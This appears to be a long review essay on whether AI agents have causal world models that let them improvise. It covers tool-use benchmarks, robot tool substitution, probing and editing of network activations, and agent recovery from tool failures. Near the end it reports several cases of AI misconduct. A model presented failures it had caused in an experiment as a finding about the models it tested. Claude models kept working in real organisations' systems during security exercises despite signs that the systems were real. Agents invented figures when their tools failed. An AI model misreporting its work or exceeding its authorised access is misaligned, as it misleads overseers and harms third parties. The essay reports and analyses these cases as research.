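A model can pick a sensible object without knowing why it would work. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by also requiring the model to identify the part of the object that would do the job. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is hard and sharp.

GPT-5.2 described about 3,800 household objects, listing each object's parts, the properties of each part, and the uses those properties make possible. Each use has conditions. For example, someone who wants to cut with a piece of glass may have to break it first, and can cut only things softer than glass. GPT-5.2 then started from particular uses and wrote about 14,000 scenarios, each with one of those uses as the best solution. Each scenario also includes 3 to 12 other objects and gives the model being tested the properties of every part.

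| | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People, on 100 of the tasks | 45.0% | 14.6% |

Guessing at random would find the right object about 14% of the time and, because objects have about seven parts on average, the right part about 2% of the time. The models did much better, but Qian and colleagues conclude that the models often pick a plausible object without understanding the physical mechanism.

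The human scores make this conclusion doubtful. Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds did worse than the average model, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the effort of tracking so many written details. Low scores on this test therefore don't show that models lack physical knowledge that people have.

The answer key may also be too narrow. GPT-5.2 wrote the key, yet when it was given only the scenarios, it chose the official part 18% of the time. Perhaps it couldn't rediscover uses it had described, or many scenarios have several good answers. Qian and colleagues report that a model acting as judge preferred the official answer to the wrong ones more than 95% of the time, but they had shown the judge the official justification. Human reviewers rated the key's answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

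Comparisons that use the same key are more reliable. Models did worse when the intended use was rare and better when the other objects had similar uses, possibly because they could infer from these what to look for. They did much worse when they had to ask for each object's description instead of receiving them all at once. On a smaller sample of tasks, GPT-5.2's score for object and part fell from 14% to 8%, and Qwen3-32B's from 25% to 7%. When GPT-5.2 got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the right object only 8% of the time. As in the blicket games, models often chose an answer before gathering the evidence they needed.

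### Changing the mechanism when a tool fails

*EscapeBench* (2024) uses text games based on escape rooms to test whether agents can try something else when their first idea doesn't work. In its 36 settings, an agent has to find unusual uses for tools or combine them into new ones. In early trials, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had particular trouble recognising goals that the game didn't state.

*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) used the same game engine but allowed several solutions to each problem. An agent that has to deal with a beehive, for instance, can put on protective clothing, calm the bees with smoke from a newspaper, phone an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree. There are 56 solutions across ten scenarios. The agent gets four attempts at each scenario, and repeated solutions don't count.

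| | Solutions found | With added software |
|---|---|---|
| Four graduate students, on average | 79.9% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.2% | 51.8% |

When a solution was blocked, the models tended to change the tool but keep the mechanism. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to open a rusted gate with a metal pipe, a trolley and a coin. When it could no longer use detergent to loosen the latch, it proposed putting detergent on the pipe. All of these ideas involved forcing or lubricating the gate.

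GPT-5.4 made a more basic causal mistake in a scenario where zombies blocked a door. A journal contained a hint that fire would drive them off, and GPT-5.4 responded by using a fire extinguisher on them. Extinguishers and fires often appear together in text, but the agent needed fire and an extinguisher puts it out.

The added software, called ReDNA, keeps a record of what has failed on each target. After enough failures, it prompts the model to list what it could do with the objects at hand, without mentioning the goal or the failures. It then adds the goal and the record of failures back to the prompt so that the model can choose among its ideas. This supplies no new facts about the objects, so the models must already have contained more information about possible uses than they were applying. For GPT-5.4, the record of failures alone raised the number of solutions from 27 to 33, and the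 full method raised it to 38.

Part of the models' disadvantage therefore came from poor use of memory, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Park and colleagues let the models see only their last ten steps, whereas the students could remember earlier attempts. The games also recognise only the solutions their designers thought of, so other workable ideas fail.

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

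### Unusual uses that nobody has to try

Psychologists have long measured creativity by asking people for unusual uses of an ordinary object, such as a brick. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared 201 people with 80 language models on this task and four others. On a scale where 0 is average, the best person scored 0.65 and the best model, a version of Kimi K2, scored 0.53.

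Answers score higher for being new and varied, whether or not they would work. One of Kimi's ideas was to carry a brick as a pretend phone on a holiday from screens, which requires no knowledge of what a brick will do. One of the best-scoring people suggested wrapping two bricks in fabric to keep heavy books upright, which requires knowing that the bricks' weight will hold the books in place.

Beaty and colleagues also found that telling models to be creative raised their scores about four times as much as turning on their reasoning did, although the two changes were tested on different groups of models. They take the difference as evidence that the tasks measure creativity and not reasoning. If so, the tasks provide little evidence about whether a model can predict what will happen when it uses an object.

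AGC-Bench also includes the MacGyver problems among the 67 text-based tests it uses to rank 83 models. Kimi K2.5 ranked first on the group of problem-solving tests, but that ranking combines the MacGyver problems with other tests.

### Predicting the result of a movement

When a robot tries out a tool, people can see whether it moves the objects as intended, so nobody has to judge how plausible the plan sounds. In *Improvisation through Physical Understanding*, Xie, Ebert and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm sweep, scrape and wipe with objects it had never handled. A person clicked on the items to move and where they should end up. The robot then generated 100 sequences of movements, predicted a video of what each would do, and ranked them by how close the items came to their targets. It repeated this with variations on the best sequences before it moved.

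When there was no ordinary tool on the table, the robot used a water bottle to sweep the rubbish aside. It used a tool to push two objects at once, but its own gripper to push a single object. Nobody had programmed it with rules about which objects are good for sweeping.

The video predictor is a world model trained mostly on about 21,000 sequences of random movements. The randomness kept confounding out of that data. But random movements rarely show how to use a tool, so people also guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations with 20 tools, and the robot recorded its own attempts at similar movements. A version of the predictor trained without the demonstrations or these attempts could predict a successful grasp when the robot missed the tool.

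Xie and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones on 20 tasks, half of them with unfamiliar tools. A robot that only imitated the demonstrations generally failed to use the tool meaningfully. A robot that planned with predicted video, but without demonstrations to suggest what to try, generally couldn't find the movements needed to pick up the tool. The full system left objects less than half as far from their targets as either simpler system did.

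This is fairly direct evidence that predicting the results of actions helps an agent use unfamiliar tools. The water bottle was new to the robot, but the improvisation was limited because the demonstrations had already shown the robot how to sweep.

### Changing one property at a time

Akbulut and colleagues built ToolAnalogy, a system designed to identify why a tool works before searching for a substitute. It starts with a robot arm that can already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. The system uses GPT-5.2 to examine the stick and suggest properties that might matter. It then changes one property at a time in a 3D model of the stick and tests in simulation whether the robot can still pull the puck.

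The stick's length, thickness and weight made a large difference, as did the length and angle of its blade. The blade's width and thickness hardly mattered. The system then tests combinations of the important properties to find the range in which the tool works. It evaluates a new object, such as a walking cane, by reshaping the model of the stick to match it and checking whether the result falls within that range. The robot lifts the object to assess its weight.

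The researchers also had the arm scoop sweets from a bowl, and had a four-legged robot find a platform to stand on so that it could reach a shelf. Each task offered seven to nine objects. If two of them were suitable, a method got two guesses, and its score was the share of the suitable tools it found:

| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAnalogy | 90% | 40% | 67% |
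| GPT-5.2, shown a picture | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, also given 3D shapes | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| MAGIC, which compares appearance and local shape | 50% | 0% | not tested |
| CoTDet, a vision model that matches objects to tasks | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Simulating every object directly | 100% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 suggested the properties for ToolAnalogy but chose tools poorly when used alone. It could evidently identify which kinds of property might matter, but not which values would work for this robot. Methods that relied on appearance tended to rank crowbars highly because a crowbar is long and hooked like a hockey stick, but it is too heavy for the robot's arm.

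The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of finding out which properties matter. ToolAnalogy also had a simulator and learned the objects' weights by lifting them, so it had information that GPT-5.2 lacked. Simulating every object directly did better than ToolAnalogy, without identifying any causal properties. The clearest benefit came from predicting whether a particular tool would work. A simulator that makes such predictions is a causal model, so the results still support the view that causal knowledge helps. But they don't show that an agent has to identify which properties make a tool work.

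Identifying those properties does have a practical advantage over direct simulation, which needs a full 3D model of every object in the room. ToolAnalogy needs a full model of only the original tool, plus a single view of each candidate. In a further test on 1,000 computer-generated objects, its predictions became more accurate as it took more of the important properties into account. This result is better evidence for the causal step, although the objects came from the same editing software that the system had used to learn.

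ToolAnalogy also casts some doubt on the claim by Roli and colleagues that no algorithm can discover new uses for objects, because it chose a selfie stick to pull a puck without being told that the stick could do this. However, people supplied both the task and the pulling movement, and the system could consider only properties that GPT-5.2 had suggested, which did not include weight at first. When a chosen tool fails, the system can request more properties, but simulation can't show that a property matters if it is never suggested.

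### What written answers leave out

A written problem contains only the properties its author thought to mention. ToolAnalogy misjudged a toy shoe because the shoe changed shape in use, and a metal spoon because of how its weight was distributed. A text description could easily omit both facts, and a grader relying on it would have no reason to mark down an answer that ignored them.

Whoever grades the answer may also make the same mistake as the model. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for models that predict what a scene will look like. A language model lists everyday objects that might replace the usual tool, such as a coin in place of a screwdriver. A coin will turn some screws, but it may be too thick for the slot or too hard to grip, and people usually find this out only by trying.

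Robot experiments have the opposite weakness, because a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to causal knowledge. GPT-5.2 may have chosen poorly because it misjudged sizes in the picture or lacked information about how little the arm could lift. A person would pick up the crowbar, notice the strain and choose something else, but GPT-5.2 had no chance to test its choice this way with the robot.

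## Evidence from inside neural networks

An agent that picks the right tool may or may not have used a causal model to choose it. Neither a model recovered from its behaviour nor written notes like Astra's can settle whether it did. Researchers can get closer to an answer by examining a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they turn an input into an output.

### Probes and edits

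A probe is a small classifier that reads a variable from a network's activations. Suppose a network decides from log messages whether to restart a server. Researchers could run it on logs from thousands of faults of known severity and train a probe on its activations to tell minor faults from major ones. If the probe also classifies new faults correctly, the activations contain information about severity.

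The network may not use the information about severity that the probe finds, since activations retain much of the input whether or not it affects the output. Researchers test this by editing the activations so that the probe's reading changes from a minor fault to a major one, then checking whether the network's choice changes accordingly. Because the edit is an intervention on the network, it can give causal evidence, while the probe shows only that activations correlate with severity.

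A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The network may not use the information, the probe may have found the wrong pattern, or the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

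In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3 or D6. The network wasn't given the board, the colours or the rules, or even the fact that E3 is next to E4. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, on test sequences it can't have memorised.

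Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. In the seventh of the network's eight layers, the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network. The comparison matters because a flexible probe might compute the board from the moves by itself, even if the network did not represent it.

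Each edit changed one square. Suppose black has a disc on C4, white has one on D4, and E4 is empty. Black can play E4 because that traps the white disc. If D4 were black, E4 would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc along another line. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed the changed disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

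Over 1,000 edits to the network's activations, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The training games could not have included these boards, so the network must have worked out the legal moves from its internal representation of the board.

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, and these got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.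 Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated edits. A probe can therefore miss information that a network uses if researchers look for the wrong variable.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the probing part of this work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

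### The board and what a move does to it

An improviser needs to know both what the situation is and how its actions would change it. The Othello edits mostly concern the current state of the board. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes precise criteria for saying that a network has and uses a world model, but it covers only the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise distinguishes models that learn regularities through passive observation from models that predict how an environment responds to an action.

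Othello-GPT represents some effects of moves. Nanda and colleagues found a pattern in its activations that marks which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed this pattern for one disc, the network's predictions mostly fit a board where that disc had not flipped, averaging 0.49 errors for that board, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

This shows that the network represents what a move has just done, but not that it can compare the effects of several moves before choosing one. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal moves, not to win, so its training didn't require that comparison.

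### Taxi routes and detours

Choosing legal moves can take very little knowledge. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

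In a harder test, researchers trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin and a destination, then a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random. In ordinary navigation, 97% of the first network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. A detour calls for a small improvisation, because the driver still has a goal but is no longer on the planned route. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

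| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of 40 turns, about the average in the first network's training data, has only a one-in-three chance of including any detour. Since 31% of routes failed, a single detour must often have been enough to make this network fail.

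The second network did much better, but Vafa and colleagues doubted that it had a coherent map either. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. In about half of cases, the network didn't treat the two routes alike. The researchers drew the street map implied by the network's routes, and it had flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network's mistakes were more than occasional random errors.

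Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from these activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the taxi's represented position to another intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 200 trials, the network chose the turn that suited the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without an edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

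In another test, they inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the intersection the move leads to, and for 93%, that intersection was among the top five. This is direct evidence that the network represents how moves change its position, as well as its current position.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network went wrong because it lost track of its position, even though its map was good. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and its signal for the current position weakens on long journeys when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. Another intersection's pattern can then take over and lead to an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on a severe version of the detour test from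 63% to 72%, which shows that at least some failures came from losing track of position.

This is an example of a possibility that Richens and colleagues raised, that an agent can have a good model but use it too poorly for anyone to recover the model from its behaviour. In the network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, activations reliably identified only 13% of intersections, and probes could recover the result of a legal move only 24% of the time, compared with 89% for the other network. It still represented the direction of its destination well enough to use. Together with some knowledge of common routes, this was apparently enough for it to navigate until it was forced to make a wrong turn.

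The training data probably explain most of the difference, because shortest routes seldom show what to do after a mistake. There were also far more random routes (91 million) than shortest routes (2.9 million). But a third network, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, also broke down under detours, so quantity alone did not help much. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forced unexpected moves on two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on expert games failed at once. Expert records can prepare a network poorly for improvising, because experts rarely get into situations that call for it.

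### Orbits predicted without forces

A network can also predict accurately from regularities that would be little help in changing the outcome. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but not what will happen to a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit.

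Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to learn this task.

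The model predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for a formula that matched the force strengths it predicted, using five samples of solar systems. They found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

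Unlike a probe or an edit, this test shows what a network draws on when it learns a new task, which may be less than it represents. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello also generalised poorly when they had to learn new facts about boards, although edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves. A poor result therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a model, but it is still relevant because an improviser has to apply what it knows to new goals.

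In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

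In the network given 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). In the network given only two, probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the dimensions less well. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy did not favor learning Newton's law.

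Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they haven't shown that the second network computes its predictions from the force. In their simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input, so a probe might detect the force even if the network doesn't use it.

### Plans in an agent trained by reward

Unlike these networks, the one that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had to choose actions that would earn a reward. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. It learned from 250 million of its own moves.

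Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the picture of the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

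They then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They edited the agent's activations to represent that it would never enter the squares on the short route and would set out along the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% after random edits of the same size. Similar edits to a box's planned path worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

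The agent therefore uses a representation of what its future actions will do to the boxes. This representation is closer to what an improviser needs than Othello-GPT's record of flipped discs. The finding also shows that a "model-free" agent, which engineers build without an explicit model of its environment, can still learn to represent the effects of its actions.

The evidence that the agent compares alternative plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent starts to form a route, then replaces it with one that works. In others, walls appear or vanish during a level and the agent adjusts its plan. These examples look like small-scale improvisation, but the edits tested only whether the agent follows its plan and did not test how it rejects a bad one.

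### Language models

Large language models are harder to study this way because nobody has a complete list of the variables they might represent, so researchers tend to test them on small tasks with known states.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines language models that write code to carry out a list of operations, and identifies parts of the network that retrieve the next operation from the instructions. When the researchers replaced what these parts read with the corresponding activations from another task, the model carried out the other task's next operation about 94% of the time, even across programming languages. These models evidently use an internal representation of what to do next. But keeping track of one's place in a list of instructions is not improvising, because the list is a plan prepared in advance.

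*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a model's representation of a future word is evidence of planning only if it causes the model to write that word and to write something earlier that prepares for it. Being able to read the word from the model's activations isn't enough.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested models on sequences of symbols that depended on a hidden state. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe could read the best possible estimate of that state. But edits did not change the model's predictions, even when the researchers replaced its whole internal state at the chosen points. The probe result alone would have suggested that the model predicted symbols by tracking their hidden cause.

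*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports something similar for an agent that had to choose its actions. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Before it began to reason, probes always correctly showed whether it had the key, and they located it to within one square 96% of the time. Editing such representations while it reasoned gave the researchers little control over its actions, but replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision changed its action.

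The probes' success is less impressive because the prompt showed the grid and stated whether the agent had the key. The edits may have done little because the model could still get this information from the prompt. The result for written reasoning is more informative. It suggests that some of a reasoning model's usable knowledge of a situation may be in its text, where a study of activations alone would miss it. This result also makes it more plausible that Astra relied on its notes, though the two models differ greatly in ability.

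These experiments used rules that the model could have met in training. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that define something new. Open models formed internal representations of the new structure but had trouble using them, even for simple tasks. The best commercial reasoning models they tested couldn't use such patterns reliably either. This is a serious weakness for an improviser, which has to act on facts it has only just discovered. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models have largely overcome this weakness in at least one setting, but those results come from the model's play, not its activations.

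### Many local rules or one model

Some researchers think networks rely on many local rules instead of a single model of the world. In their study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that found "bags of heuristics" inside networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic. The different force laws for different samples fit this description.

Othello-GPT provides some evidence for both views. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed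 the network's predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

Vafa and colleagues also found that when they trained networks to draw the Othello board, the drawing was often wrong but allowed exactly the right moves. They suggest that such networks group together situations that allow the same next moves, even if they differ otherwise. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi network too, where intersections with the same exits have similar representations. But that network still distinguished almost all of its intersections, and the grouping was useful because if the network confused two intersections with the same exits, its next turn would still be legal. A network can therefore group situations by available moves and still have a detailed map.

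Local rules and causal models also overlap, because a structural causal model is itself a collection of local rules, one for each variable. Each rule stays the same when somebody changes another part of the system, so an agent can combine the rules in new ways. A rule such as "turn left after the third junction on the way to the station" lacks this property, because it stops working when the driver starts from somewhere else.

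People often rely on rules of this narrower kind too. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets long before anyone knew about gravity, and many commuters know their way to work only as a series of turns. People can also predict that a porcupine would pop a balloon without having a complete model of the physical world. So a network's use of shortcuts is not a good reason to deny that it also has causal knowledge. But a commuter who knows only the turns will be lost when a road is closed, unless she can look at a map or ask someone, and the taxi network trained on shortest routes could do neither.

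## Agents at work outside the laboratory

Work rarely goes exactly to plan. A language-model agent updating customer records may find that a program has stopped responding, the records have a new format, or an error message is misleading. To finish the job, the agent has to improvise, though often only a little.

### When a tool breaks

Researchers study these moments by giving an agent a realistic task and deliberately breaking one of its tools, the programs it calls to read files, search databases or change settings. Faults with different causes can look alike but need different responses. Suppose an agent uses a tool to restart a server:

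| What went wrong | What the agent sees | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The network failed for a moment | An error | Try again |
| The restart tool no longer works | An error | Find another way, or stop and say so |
| The server restarted, but the confirmation got lost | An error | Check the server before trying again |
| The tool restarted the wrong server | A normal confirmation | Check that the right server restarted |

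*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. They also raised false alarms 26.8% of the time. If false alarms are equally common when a value is wrong, the agents really detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Asking them to check the result of every tool call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

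Reasoning models changed their plans more often than standard versions of the same models, but they noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so recovery is fairly judged against that rate. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. It is also the fault most like a MacGyver problem, because the usual plan is no longer possible. If some tasks had no solution without the tool, 39.9% understates what the agents could do.

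### Diagnosing a fault or just retrying

Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary, but an agent can retry without working out what went wrong. Software outside the model may even trigger the retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that Google's toolkit for building agents has a plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times.

A further experiment in *Beyond Function Calling* is more informative about diagnosis. On a sample of 200 tasks, researchers waited until a model had failed, then told it briefly what was wrong with its tools. This raised the accuracy of five models by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy they had lost to the faults. Some of the gain may have come from having another attempt, but its size suggests that the models could often work around a fault once told what it was, and that their main difficulty was identifying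 the cause.

Retrying after an error can do harm if the action has already worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studied cases like the lost confirmation, where an action may have worked despite the error. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. In a customer-activation task, this produced duplicate messages, which defeated the task's purpose. Software that checked the state of the system before allowing a retry reduced the repetition. The check separates two explanations of the same error, much as trying object B alone does in the blicket game. But people designed the check, so its success doesn't show that an agent would think of it.

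An agent can also recover without understanding what went wrong. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) tested simple repair routines, which recovered in about half of cases when a tool's required format changed or a call timed out. With format changes, however, they also broke more of the task's rules. They never succeeded on tasks that limited how often they could call a tool or on tasks with authorisation faults. A recovery rate of 50% is therefore weak evidence of causal knowledge unless a fixed routine can't repair the faults.

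When recovery fails, an agent may repeat itself, lose track of the goal or make up an answer. For example, an agent that can't open a sales database might invent a plausible figure for last month's sales. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that using a second model to check the agent's work against the tools' output reduced fabrication and increased correct recoveries. It also found that failures are hard to classify. Two AI judges agreed only moderately when sorting agents' behaviour into types (κ = 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much more closely when they only had to compare answers with the truth (κ = 0.91). Figures for how often agents "diagnose" or "merely retry" may be similarly uncertain if they depend on a judge's interpretation of the agent's behaviour.

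Sometimes an agent should stop because no available approach will work. The prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026) warns agents that tools may fail and tells them to report the failed step if they have no alternative. An agent in ordinary use may get no such warning. *Bench2Robust* (2026) leaves unsolvable tasks out of its main evaluation because existing marking schemes give no credit for stopping correctly. Its scores therefore don't measure whether agents can recognize such tasks, which GPT-4 often failed to do on the written MacGyver problems.

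Reported errors seem to cause less trouble in some kinds of office work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined agents carrying out tasks in ServiceNow, a business software system. Errors were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, which suggests that the agents generally recovered from individual errors. They failed when they stopped making progress. Some ended early, and a few seem to have got stuck in loops of more than 30 calls. But this comparison counts only errors the software reported, the kind that agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also usually noticed.

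### Research tasks at Epoch AI

In real work, an agent may have to notice faults that nobody planted, including ones it caused itself. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in the October round of tests. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

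Astra had caused the failures itself and could have found this out by raising the limit for a few runs. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, the same model ran controlled experiments without being told to, but it was choosing among the variables of a system under study. In its own experiment, it would have had to consider a setting that it had no reason to treat as part of the system.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They did better on some other work, and two Claude models reached a contractor's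 level at analysing a data centre.

Relying on a first attempt is a serious weakness in an improviser, because makeshift plans often have flaws that only checking reveals. The other weaknesses are weaker evidence about causal knowledge. A researcher may understand what produced a result and still misjudge which result matters most to readers. Employees also learn an organisation's standards over months, while a model has to infer them from instructions and examples.

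### Right about actions, wrong about the situation

An agent can predict the effect of each action well and still misjudge its situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

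The models worked for many hours, and Claude Mythos 5 found new approaches when earlier ones failed, which requires a good understanding of what particular actions do. But the models tended to ignore or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. This resembles the confirmation bias that models showed in the number game, but here the mistake affected real organisations.

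Mythos 5 may have had a wrong model of its situation, or it may have had enough information to doubt that model and continued anyway. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but it now regrets making such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs.

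### What watching an agent can't settle

Anthropic could test these explanations because it could rerun the task with one thing changed. Most accounts of agents at work include no such comparison. If an agent repairs a company's server, an observer can't tell whether a fixed repair routine would have worked just as well, or whether the agent would have handled a slightly different fault. The agent may also have recalled the repair from a forum post, in which case it didn't improvise.

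The cases people hear about are also a poor sample. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four. But it was looking for incidents, so its search did not measure how often a model correctly recognised that a system was real and left it alone. Companies choosing demonstrations, by contrast, have an incentive to show the runs in which an agent did something clever.

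Researchers can reduce the problem of recall by setting a task whose answer is newer than the model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique that would match the gains from one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test has so far compared agents with only one human technique, so it gives a rough idea of the gap at best.

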